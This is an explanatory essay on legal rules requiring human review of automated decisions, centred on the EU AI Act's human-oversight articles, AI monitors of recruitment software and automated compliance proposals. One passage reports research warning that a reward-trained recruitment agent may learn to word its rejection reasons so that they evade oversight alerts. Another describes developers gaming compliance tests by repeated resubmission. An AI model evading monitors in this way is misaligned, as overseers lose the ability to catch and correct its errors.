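A loan officer who studies the file would probably spot the payment and ask about it. But if the officer overlooks it and refuses her after a genuine review, she would have no right in the EU under Article 22 to have a second person review the refusal, because the original decision was not solely automated. In Colorado, the bank could rebut the presumption, and she would lose that law's right to an explanation and an appeal. Real human involvement in the first decision therefore removes these later protections. That may be reasonable if the first reviewer did the job properly, but even a careful reviewer can be wrong.

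### Who may deny medical care

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is much plainer about who must decide. It covers health insurers that use software to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that decision. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

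This law requires a person with a particular competence and a licence they could lose, so a careful employee without those qualifications would not satisfy it. Article 22, by contrast, leaves the employer to find someone suitable.

The express ban on software covers refusing, delaying and cutting back care, but not approving it, because a wrongly refused scan may leave a patient untreated, while a wrongly approved one does the patient little harm. A bank could voluntarily adopt a similar rule by letting its AI reviewer overturn refusals but never confirm them, and sending the remaining refusals to an officer.

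California has since extended similar protection to employment. Dent (2026) reported the new law on 1 October in *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*.

### Whether a decision needs a mind

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court read the ordinary word "decision" as requiring a human. Pintarich owed tax and interest. A tax officer entered information into a system that generated letters from a template, which produced a letter offering to settle for about A$839,000, including interest. The officer did not check the letter before it went out. Pintarich paid, but the tax office later said the letter had been a mistake and he still owed interest.

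Pintarich argued that the letter was a binding decision to waive the rest of the interest. The Full Federal Court disagreed by two to one. A decision generally needs a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of that conclusion. The letter was an outward sign, but the officer had never concluded that the tax office should waive the interest, so there was no decision.

The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, thought that this idea of a decision no longer fitted government by computer. People need to be able to rely on official letters, and they cannot see whether an official went through the required reasoning before one was sent. In this case, requiring human thought meant that the tax office was not bound by a letter its software had produced, to the detriment of the citizen who had relied on it.

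Legislatures can avoid the problem by stating who is responsible for automated decisions. Australia's Migration Act, for example, allows computer programs to make certain decisions and treats those decisions as the minister's own. Under such a clause, a decision doesn't require a mental process, but the affected person can still challenge the public authority responsible for it.

### Whether the person matters in themselves

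People who defend a right to a human decision often appeal to dignity. They argue that the bank should consider Marsh as a particular person with reasons of her own, not just as data resembling other people who failed to repay. But a loan officer can also reduce her to a type. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment let gender affect their choices even without AI, and an employee with 72 seconds would learn almost nothing about her. The argument from dignity therefore supports a right to have a person consider the case attentively, which costs much more to provide than simply having a person make the decision.

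Being heard has more practical value. When Marsh explains that the shop pays for storage, a good officer can recognise that this matters even if the form has no box for it. The officer might also hesitate before a grave decision (Fuller's cautionary function). An automated appeal could accept her explanation at midnight, in any language, and correct the payment within seconds. It would serve her better here because the mistake is a simple matter of fact, but it might serve her worse if she asked for leniency after a bereavement. Software can apply a rule to such a request only if the rule anticipates it, and software that improvises may treat similar people differently.

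In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should themselves be open to similar judgment. A loan officer may need a loan, and a judge could stand trial, but software will never be in either position. Making the software more accurate does not address this argument. Naming a senior manager addresses it only partly, because that manager answers to a regulator for the whole system and will probably never meet Marsh.

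The legal scholar Aziz Huq replied to arguments of this kind in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), suggesting that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might protect people better, since human decisions can also be biased and opaque. This reply is stronger when people need a fast decision, since someone who needs a deposit by Friday gains little from a careful human review that takes 45 days.

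An automated check can also help people who never appeal. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants a year, and one in ten of them asks for a human review. If reviewers correct 80 per cent of the mistakes they see, they help 80 people. An AI that rechecks every refusal and corrects only half of the mistakes helps 500.

But the bank can use both. If the AI rechecks everyone first, 500 wrongly refused applicants remain. If one in ten of them asks for a person to review the decision, and the reviewers are just as successful, they correct another 40, bringing the total to 540. The reviewers must also read appeals from people the bank was right to refuse, so the cost depends on how many such appeals there are, but it is still much lower than having an officer study every application.

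This weakens the case for abolishing the right to human review on request, since a fast automated appeal can provide most of its benefits while that right remains. It does not show that a person must take part in every original decision. Marsh could accept the quick automated answer or, if it did not satisfy her, insist on review by a person. That choice protects her only if the refusal letter clearly tells her about it.

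## Which oversight tasks the EU AI Act lets machines do

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from certain automated decisions about them, while the EU AI Act regulates the AI systems themselves. The Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems whether or not anyone objects to a decision. These include software that selects job applicants and software that assesses creditworthiness, like the software that refused Elena Marsh's loan.

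The Act divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a supermarket chain buys recruitment software, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. Article 14 sets out what kind of system the software company must build, and Article 26 sets out how the chain must use it.

### The clauses one by one

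The table follows the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, and *Article 26*. Neither article mentions automated overseers, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Clause | What it requires | What software may do |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | Assist, by providing the interface. It does not count as the overseer |
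| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Assist, since software can reduce the same risks |
| 14(3) | Oversight measures fit the system's risk, autonomy and context. The provider builds them in or specifies them for the deployer | Do the task where the measure is technical, such as an automatic limit |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits and monitor it for anomalies | Do the continuous watching, but only assist with understanding |
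| 14(4)(b) | Overseers stay aware of automation bias | Assist, for example by inserting test cases with known errors |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Assist, with the interpretation tools that the clause mentions |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to override its output | Recommend an override and carry it out. Software's own decision does not count |
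| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene, or stop the system so that it halts safely | Carry out the stop, or trigger an extra one. A person must still be able to stop it |
| 14(5) | At least two people separately verify certain biometric matches | Assist. It does not count as either person |
| 26(2) | The deployer assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Support those people. It cannot take the assignment |
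| 26(5) | The deployer monitors the system according to its instructions | Do the task, because the clause does not specify who must watch |

Article 14(2) is the best basis for an argument from functional equivalence, because it states what oversight is for. If a second AI prevented more harm than a recruiter, the chain could argue that it served that purpose better. But the clause adds that oversight matters particularly where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy and robustness. An AI that corrects another AI's mistakes makes the whole system more accurate, so it looks more like a way to meet those requirements than like the human oversight the Act adds to them.

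Preventing errors is only one purpose of human oversight. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) also point to accountability and empathy, and argue that involving people would remain "a normative and political choice" even if machines could do all the overseeing. They find that the Act only partly provides for these aims.

The monitoring duty in Article 26(5) leaves the most room for automation. It falls on the deployer, which is usually an organisation and can use software to monitor a system continuously. Banks and other financial institutions fulfil this duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law, but they must still assign people under Article 26(2).

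Automated monitoring still creates work for people. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk as defined in the Act, the deployer must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. An alert could give the deployer that reason even if the monitoring software closed it a second later. The chain would then be in a similar position to Knight Capital, whose staff did not read the emails about its faulty router in time.

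### Two people for one face

Article 14(5) is the Act's clearest requirement that humans carry out an oversight task. It covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose a stadium lawfully uses such software to find banned fans, and the software produces 1,000 false matches a year. Each guard wrongly confirms 10 per cent of the false matches they check. If two guards judge independently, about 10 false matches get past both. If the second guard always copies the first, 100 do. This is a good reason to read "separately" as requiring each guard to judge without seeing the other's answer.

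Now suppose the stadium replaces the second guard with an AI that wrongly confirms only 1 per cent of false matches. If its errors are independent of the first guard's, about one false match a year gets through, a tenth as many as with two independent guards. But this arrangement breaks the law because only one natural person has verified each match.

The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception removes the requirement for a second person but does not assign that person's task to a machine. The rest of Article 14 still applies, so someone must be able to disregard the match.

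### Being able to oversee and actually overseeing

Apart from the two-person rule, Article 14 mostly describes what people must be able to do. The provider must build a system that people "can" effectively oversee, and its design must "enable" them to understand, override and stop it, as appropriate and proportionate. On what might be called the capability reading, the law requires nothing more, so software may do the continuous watching as long as a suitable person understands the system and can step in.

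The two-person rule supports this reading. It requires people to check every match before anyone acts on it, which suggests the drafters would have used similar words elsewhere if they had wanted a person to examine every output. Corrêa and colleagues also point out that the Act has no provisions on the duration of human oversight.

On the active reading, people must actually exercise judgement. Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a stop button that nobody ever has reason to press does not reduce any risk. Baum and Laux argue that legal oversight requires someone who is not only in a position to intervene but also prepared and genuinely able to do so. They add that a person who watches and decides not to intervene is still useful, because they would have stopped a faulty output. If only software monitors the system, the person would stop only the faults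 it reports.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the two articles are read as duties on different companies. A software company cannot make a supermarket's recruiters pay attention, so Article 14 can only require it to give them the means to oversee the system. The supermarket can control what its recruiters do, and Article 26(2) requires it to assign "human oversight" itself to people. Requiring those people to have training and authority would have little point if they never had to use either. The capability reading, that people must be able to oversee the system, therefore fits Article 14 better, and the active reading, that they must actually oversee it, fits Article 26(2) better.

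On this combined reading, software may monitor every application, but people must also respond to what it finds, check some of what it passes and change the arrangement when it works badly. The Act does not specify how much human involvement is enough. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risk, so a system that rejects job applicants should need more human attention than one that assigns interview rooms, which would probably not be high-risk.

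The provider's instructions may settle the question first. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its staff and resources, but that freedom is for carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. If the software company's instructions require a recruiter to review every alert, the chain cannot let an AI close them, whichever reading of the Act is right.

### The case for supervisory agents

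In a comment on the Commission's Futurium discussion platform, Remy Wehrung responded to Phiri's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026) by arguing for automated supervisory agents. This is one user's opinion, not the Commission's. Wehrung doubted that many organisations would rely on employees to supervise every AI-assisted decision continuously and document that supervision, and suggested that AI agents could do this work instead. The agents would run alongside the main system, capture the context of each decision, record when someone could have intervened, and assess whether the legal conditions for oversight were met. Wehrung concluded that an organisation might be able to show that it complied with Article 14 without having people perform every oversight activity.

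This is probably right as a claim about activities. Article 26(5) does not specify who must do the monitoring, and no clause requires an employee to compile the evidence by hand. But Articles 14(1), 14(4) and 26(2) all refer to "natural persons", and an agent is not a natural person, however well it performs. Wehrung's agents are also meant to ensure that human oversight remains available and effective, so there must still be a human overseer.

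Another user, Mototsugu Shiraki, agreed the next day that automated tools would play a growing part in showing compliance, but observed that they can only verify that someone took an oversight step. They cannot supply the person's reasons if nobody recorded them. An agent could report that a recruiter opened an alert and clicked "confirm", but it would have to invent the reason for the click.

The Act now contains an equivalence rule, but only other legal requirements can count as equivalent, not supervisory agents. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets the Commission limit certain requirements, including Article 14, where other EU product law gives equivalent or higher protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The rule covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices, not recruitment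 software. The regulation left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

### Ten thousand applications a day

Suppose the supermarket chain receives 10,000 job applications a day. Its software shortlists 2,000 applicants and rejects 8,000, of whom 150 should have been shortlisted.

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on a typical design for an AI recruitment system. The software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into a form it can compare, scores the applicants and ranks them in a shortlist. HR staff make the final decision. This step protects the 2,000 applicants on the chain's shortlist much better than the 8,000 others, whose applications the recruiters may never open.

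The chain adds an AI monitor that compares each rejection with the applicant's CV. The monitor raises 200 alerts a day, 120 of which concern real mistakes, and misses another 30 mistakes. A recruiter takes six minutes to review one application carefully.

Reading everything would take 1,000 hours a day, or 125 full-time recruiters. Reading only the 200 alerts would take 20 hours, which three recruiters could manage. If the chain gave all the alerts to one recruiter, they would have 2.4 minutes for each. The chain could still claim to have assigned someone, but not that the person had the "necessary support" that Article 26(2) requires.

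The monitor could also close the alerts itself. Suppose it rechecks all 200, reinstates 110 applicants whom the software wrongly rejected, and confirms the other 90 rejections, 10 of which are mistakes. If recruiters would have corrected only 90 of the 120 mistakes, the monitor corrects 20 more a day.

| Arrangement | Recruiters' time per day | Capability reading | Active reading |
|---|---|---|---|
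| Recruiters review every application | 1,000 hours | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Recruiters review all 200 alerts | 20 hours | Satisfied | Probably satisfied if they also sample other rejections |
| Monitor reinstates 110 applicants, recruiters review the other 90 alerts and 30 random rejections | 12 hours | Satisfied | Arguably satisfied |
| Monitor closes all 200 alerts, recruiters only have a stop button | None | Arguable | Not satisfied |

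If the monitor closes every alert, the chain has in practice assigned the oversight of rejections to software. That very probably breaches Article 26(2), even though the monitor helps 20 more applicants. The chain would also struggle to defend the monitor as a replacement for human oversight, because the monitor may itself need human oversight. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", which fairly describes what the monitor does when it confirms a rejection. People must be able to oversee the monitor whether it is a separate system or part of the original one.

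The mixed arrangement keeps most of the monitor's advantage. Applicants the monitor reinstates join the shortlist, where a recruiter considers them anyway, and a recruiter looks at each case before the monitor confirms a rejection. A person therefore considers every applicant the monitor has flagged, and the chain's recruiters spend eight fewer hours than if they reviewed all the alerts.

The 30 random rejections come from the 7,800 that the monitor passed without an alert, which include the 30 mistakes it missed. A sample of this size contains a mistake about once every nine days. Over a year, this sampling could reveal whether the monitor is getting worse, but it does almost nothing for individual applicants. If no person was otherwise involved, those rejections would still be solely automated decisions under GDPR Article 22.

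If the software emails each rejection immediately and fills interview slots the same afternoon, a recruiter who reverses a rejection the next day may be too late. The chain could hold all rejections until the recruiters have finished with that day's alerts. Otherwise, their power to override the software "in any particular situation" would often have no practical effect.

### Agents and oversight arranged in advance

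The Act does not define AI agents, and its high-risk rules depend mainly on what a system is for. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) explains that an agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that drafts sales emails generally is not, even if both have the same technical design. The paper reported that in early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The Digital Omnibus has since added "Agentic AI" to a list of technologies that certification bodies use when they apply for official designation. The list concerns who may assess agents and does not address how people should oversee them.

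Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, may teach an agent to evade oversight. For example, a recruitment agent rewarded for speed might learn to word its reasons for rejecting people so that they do not trigger an alert. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes over time in ways nobody can trace. If so, a company may need automated monitoring to use some agents lawfully, even though the monitoring would not count as the human oversight the Act also requires.

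Baum and colleagues propose that people oversee an agent mainly before and after it acts, an approach they consider "arguably in line" with Article 14. They build on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of the five parts of a supervisor's work: planning the task, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the results. Their proposal relies mainly on planning, teaching and learning.

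At the supermarket chain, recruiters could decide in advance that the agent must never reject someone because of a career break and must refer any applicant who mentions a disability. Each month they would inspect what it had done and revise the rules. They would have to spell out more than for a new colleague, who already shares some of the firm's unwritten expectations and can tell them whether an instruction makes sense.

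Rules set in advance fit Article 14(3), which allows oversight measures that the provider builds in or specifies before use. They fit Article 14(4)(d) less well, because it requires people to be able to override the output in any particular situation, and advance rules don't give them that ability. Baum and colleagues partly address this by having the agent refer certain cases to a person. The chain would still need to let recruiters find and reverse decisions in cases that neither the rules nor the agent identifies as needing a person.

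### What logs can prove

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If a rejected applicant complains in the eighth month, the deployer may have already deleted the logs.

Even a complete log may not show that anyone could have intervened. Suppose the chain's log contains these entries:

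- 14:02:10 – Monitor raises an alert about a rejection.
- 14:02:11 – System sends the rejection email.
- 16:30:00 – Recruiter confirms the rejection.

The log proves that a recruiter clicked a button, but it does not show whether the recruiter had authority to reinstate the applicant, whether an interview place was still available at 16:30, or what was on the screen.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, by Jeroen Janssen, proposes a test for whether a record can establish that a person was able to intervene. The record must show who held authority at the moment of decision and whether that person still had enough time to act. Adding more entries that lack this information does not help. Janssen presents this condition as necessary but not sufficient, since a company's well-structured record can still be false or incomplete. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three expert panels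 would try to answer legal questions from different kinds of record, but has not yet reported results.

Some of this information exists only briefly, so software has to capture it at the time. Royce Priem, another participant in the Futurium discussion, pointed out that no later documentation can reconstruct what an overseer saw or whether intervention was still possible. The chain could save the recruiter's screen, the model version, the recruiter's permissions and the time at which the rejection would become hard to reverse. The recruiter would still have to write down the reason for the decision.

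Such records would be useful evidence in a dispute under either reading of the Act. Under the capability reading, they show that the recruiter could have reversed the rejection. Under the active reading, the chain also has to show that its recruiters use this power, and a year of records in which they confirmed all 50,000 alerts, usually within four seconds, would suggest that they do not.

### What a European standard would settle

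Words such as "effectively" and "proportionate" leave a software company unsure whether its design is good enough. A harmonised standard can reduce that uncertainty. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission asks a European standards body to turn a legal requirement into technical specifications, which experts from industry, academia and society draft. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

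After that, authorities must presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the legal requirement unless they can prove otherwise. This rebuttable "presumption of conformity" favours the company, unlike Colorado's presumption about automated decisions. The EU presumption offers some of the advance certainty that a qualified signature gives under eIDAS.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the requirement in question. For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) also applies the presumption to the requirements in the part of the Act that contains Article 14, but Article 26 is in the next part. A standard on human oversight would therefore help the software company show that recruiters can oversee its product, but it would probably not create a presumption that the supermarket chain had assigned suitable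 recruiters or given them enough time.

The standard on human oversight is still a draft, and its number has changed. Nannini and colleagues report that in January 2026 the working draft prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight. By May, prEN 18229-1 covered only logging, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Transparency is now in part 2 and human oversight in part 3, prEN 18229-3, so older articles that cite prEN 18229-1 for human oversight are out of date.

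DIN, the German standards body, published the new draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft contains terms, concepts, requirements and guidance for overseeing AI in any sector, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. While it remains a draft, it creates no presumption of conformity, and its requirements may still change.

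Another AI standard, EN 18286 on quality management for high-risk AI, has already completed the process. On 19 October the Commission announced that the Official Journal had published a reference to it (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*). EN 18286 concerns how a provider runs its organisation, so it does not settle what effective human oversight is.

Even an approved standard on human oversight could not make a second AI count as a natural person, but it could influence how much work people keep, for example by accepting a design in which recruiters see only the alerts. Job applicants have a stake in that choice but little chance to follow it. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft, and experts join the drafting through their national standards bodies. On 27 November, Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, asked the Commission to make this process more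 transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Guidelines and dates

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company cannot avoid these duties by having a person make the final decision. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose or the area in which people use it. The Act requires human involvement for high-risk systems.

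DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* notes that a recruitment system may be high-risk even if a recruiter formally makes the final decision, provided that its output heavily influences which candidates advance. The supermarket chain's software does this, since it removes 8,000 applicants a day before the recruiters begin.

The Commission presented the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* reports that there was no formal timetable for adopting them. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, and they cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission said it would issue separate guidelines on how to comply, and the amended Act requires it to cover Articles 14 and 26. In those guidelines, the Commission could say whether an overseer may rely on software for the continuous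 watching, but only the EU Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

Companies have some time before they must choose between the two readings. The Digital Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's high-risk list, including recruitment and credit scoring. The legislature moved that date partly because the standards were late. Both articles apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

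Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. If a system was on the market or in use before the relevant date, these rules apply only once its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model, so the chain could install an unchanged recruitment system in 2029 without having to assign overseers under Article 26. If the software company later added a monitor that closed alerts without a recruiter, that might well count as a significant change and bring the system under the human-oversight rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

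## A proposal to treat approved compliance software as evidence of compliance

A company that follows a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) suggest that companies could earn similar treatment by using approved software. One of them favours significant regulation of AI and the other a more hands-off approach, and they look for terms that both camps could accept.

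The proposal is based on a prediction, called automated compliance, that AI systems will be able to do much of the work regulations impose, cheaply and by themselves. Software could test a model for dangerous abilities, watch for security incidents, write transparency reports and correspond with the regulator. The savings could be large, since regulation-related tasks make up 1.34 per cent of an average firm's labour costs, according to one cited estimate.

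They accept that some costs will remain. An AI agent that works only through a computer cannot physically guard a data centre, and no software can shorten a compulsory six-month wait before a release. Some safety tests also need people to think of ways to make a model misbehave. They add that many governance tasks "should remain exclusively human", but do not say which. They do not argue that software can satisfy existing mandates for human oversight.

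### Delaying a law until software can do the work

Regulating AI early may burden small firms with heavy costs, but legislators who wait may act too late. O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", under which a legislature passes a law now that takes effect only once software can do the compliance work cheaply. This trigger would create a new duty when software performs well, whereas the American rail waiver restores a human duty when track defects exceed set limits.

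The proposal's example is an imaginary law that fines anyone who exports certain models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) without authorisation. The law covers models that took more than $10 million of computing power to train and would substantially help someone without advanced training in synthetic biology to engineer a pathogen. "Substantially" means raising the person's chance of success by 50 per cent or halving the cost, compared with having only the internet. Assessing this now depends heavily on human experts, whom large companies can afford more easily than small companies can.

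The law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system exists that:

- can determine whether the law covers a model,
- has a false positive rate and a false negative rate of at most 1 per cent each,
- is available to all regulated firms on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, for at most $10,000 per evaluation, and
- produces an easily interpretable summary for additional human review.

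The numbers are placeholders that a legislature could change. The price cap would protect every regulated firm, while the usual thresholds based on computing power exempt only the smaller ones. The last condition makes human review easier, but the clause does not require anyone to read the summary.

*AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026), a summary of the paper, concedes that nothing in the clause forces the Secretary to decide. An administration that disliked the law could delay it for years. The legislature could limit the delay by setting a date on which the law takes effect even without a decision, though small firms might then have to comply before cheap software exists.

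Dangerous models may also be developed before software that can detect them. O'Keefe and Frazier reply that AI too weak to automate compliance is probably less dangerous, at least where the danger grows with general ability. Their reply is less reassuring about pathogens, because a model could become good at biology before anyone has built a reliable test for that ability.

### What a 1 per cent error rate means

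Suppose that firms test 1,000 models and the law covers 10 of them. Software that just meets both limits would, on average, produce these results:

| | Covered by the law | Not covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.9 | 9.9 | 19.8 |
| Cleared | 0.1 | 980.1 | 980.2 |

The software flags about 20 models, and half of those flags are wrong. The law covers only 10 of the 1,000 models, so a small error rate among the other 990 produces as many flags as the 10 covered models do. If the law covered 100 of the 1,000, the software would flag 108, and only 9 of those flags would be wrong.

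A regulator that fined firms based on a flag alone would therefore be wrong about half the time. A result that clears a model is much better evidence, since only about one cleared model in 9,800 would be covered. Experts could examine the 20 flagged models by hand instead of all 1,000, though AI would then run the oversight of the other 980.

All this assumes that the software misses only 1 per cent of covered models, which would be very hard to prove. If only ten dangerous models were available for testing and the software caught them all, its miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 26 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was no more than 1 per cent, testers would need to run the software on about 300 dangerous models without a single miss. There may not be that many, and building them for a test would be reckless. Testers could use harmless stand-ins, but the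 result would then depend on how closely these resembled dangerous models.

### What the presumption would add

O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that if regulators can identify software that reliably helps firms comply, they could treat firms that use it properly more favourably. This does not depend on delaying a law. Regulators might inspect such firms less often, or courts might apply a rebuttable presumption that a firm complied while using the software. The strongest version would make proper use conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would block negligence claims.

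Like eIDAS certification of electronic signatures, this approach gives companies some certainty in advance. But treating the software as conclusive evidence of compliance would prevent an injured person from showing that it had made a mistake, which is hard to justify when the software's miss rate is difficult to measure.

A rebuttable presumption would help a firm more under a law that requires the firm to demonstrate compliance than in an ordinary enforcement case. In an ordinary case, the government already has to prove a breach, so the presumption would matter only if it made the government produce stronger evidence.

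The presumption would not let the bank in the earlier examples replace its fraud analysts. Suppose a law requires an employee to review every blocked payment, and approved software checks the bank's records and reports that employees reviewed all 1,000 payments blocked yesterday. The bank could use the report as evidence that its analysts had done the reviews. If the bank had no analysts, the regulator could rebut the presumption by pointing that out.

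### Manipulation, vendors and re-testing

O'Keefe and Frazier would deny the presumption to firms that give the software incomplete or misleading information, or knowingly manipulate it. A developer might also obtain a pass by repeatedly making small changes to a model and resubmitting it. If a covered model had a 1 per cent chance of passing each test and the results were independent, 100 attempts would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one pass. They would cost $1 million, a tenth of the training spending that brings a model under the law. Real results would not be fully independent, because software that flags a dangerous model will often flag a close variant. Regulators should still require a record of every attempt, including failures.

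If only a few vendors sold approved software, they could charge high prices, so O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators might start such a scheme only when several vendors qualify. When vendors compete, however, a developer has reason to choose the one most likely to clear its model. Vendors could also share a weakness if they all built their products on the same AI model, perhaps one made by a company they were supposed to check.

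O'Keefe and Frazier warn that a malicious developer could use the test's results as a training signal to make a model better at engineering pathogens. The sample clause increases this risk because it requires the software to be available to every regulated firm.

Approval can also become outdated. The sample clause provides for one determination by the Secretary and no re-testing. If developers invented a new kind of model and the software missed 20 per cent of the dangerous ones, a presumption of compliance would protect the developers of the models it missed. Approval should therefore apply to a particular version of the software and particular kinds of model, and lapse unless someone repeats the tests.

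*AIReg-Bench* (2025), an early test of compliance software, compares language models' assessments of compliance with the EU AI Act to those of legal experts. Its first experiments showed both promise and limitations. Because a language model helped generate the sample cases, good results would not show how well the software works when a real firm is trying to deceive it.

Several American states have considered approving organisations instead of software. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a model in which a company volunteers for certification by an independent verification organisation and receives some protection from liability in return. California's legislature has since passed a bill on independent verification, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Citizen Portal reports that a witness told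 Ohio legislators about a draft provision that would give developers who complete the process a rebuttable presumption in court.

An organisation can update its tests without waiting for a new law, but it still needs oversight. A bill in the Minnesota Legislature would provide this by licensing these organisations and creating an advisory council.

### Whether compliance will cost almost nothing

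The law professor Paul Ohm goes further in *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), arguing that AI will bring compliance costs so close to zero that legislators should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. By "burden" Ohm means paperwork and the interpretation, judgement and coordination behind it, but not the cost of changing what a firm does. If a city bans facial recognition, for example, Ohm does not count what the police spend on dismantling their system and finding other ways to investigate.

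Ohm also argues that software could perform every compliance obligation in the EU AI Act "partially or entirely". Software can perform the human oversight obligation only partially, because the Act reserves the overseer's role for people. Ohm accepts a similar limit for rules that require people to work with one another, such as review by an oversight committee, which "cannot be fully automated, by definition".

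O'Keefe and Frazier think the costs that software cannot remove will be larger than Ohm expects. They also point out that even if costs eventually fall to nearly zero, legislators still have to decide what to do until then.

If Ohm is mostly right, firms may push harder to remove people from oversight. Suppose a firm spends $800,000 a year on paperwork and $200,000 on reviewers the law requires. If software cuts the paperwork bill by 95 per cent, the total falls from $1 million to $240,000, and the reviewers' share rises from 20 to 83 per cent, which makes them the obvious place to look for savings. A legislature that wants to keep the reviewers will need a better reason than that their work has not yet been automated.

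### Delegating governance to software

Once a program's result carries legal weight, the program does part of the regulator's job. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for guidance in American administrative law, which deals with a similar problem because Congress gives power to agencies that know more about their fields than Congress or the courts do, and that may drift from their original purpose.

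Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be very explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. The agency must consider the evidence, hear from the public before it makes a rule, and give the true reasons it had when it made a decision. A judge who cannot tell whether a technical decision is correct can still check whether the agency met these requirements.

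O'Keefe and Frazier's sample clause does fairly well by these standards. The 50 per cent tests give the software a clear principle, an accountable official decides whether the software is good enough, and the summary is supposed to explain each result. The clause does not itself provide for public comment, which Congress required before an agency could lift an exclusion from ESIGN.

Caputo would often leave the final decision to a person. For example, an AI could research and propose the threshold at which a developer must test a model for serious risks, and an accountable human might still accept or reject it. An AI could also decide how to divide a limited budget for safety testing, with a human approving very large changes. Caputo suggests that people may need to design the rules on autonomous military AI themselves, or closely instruct and oversee any AI that does.

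The comparison between compliance software and agencies is weakest when it comes to checking the reasons for a decision. A court can compare an official's explanation with emails and testimony, but a program's explanation may have little to do with how it reached its result, so a reviewer who reads the software's summary cannot yet be sure that it gives the real reasons. Caputo hopes that research into the inner workings of AI, and monitoring of its written reasoning, will eventually reveal more than courts learn about human agencies.

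Adding more procedure does not always help, either. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that accumulated procedural requirements have made government harder to understand and less effective.

### Who may perform an Illinois audit

A new audit requirement in Illinois will show how far software can go in checking compliance. Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. From 1 January 2028, those with annual revenue above $500 million must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports.

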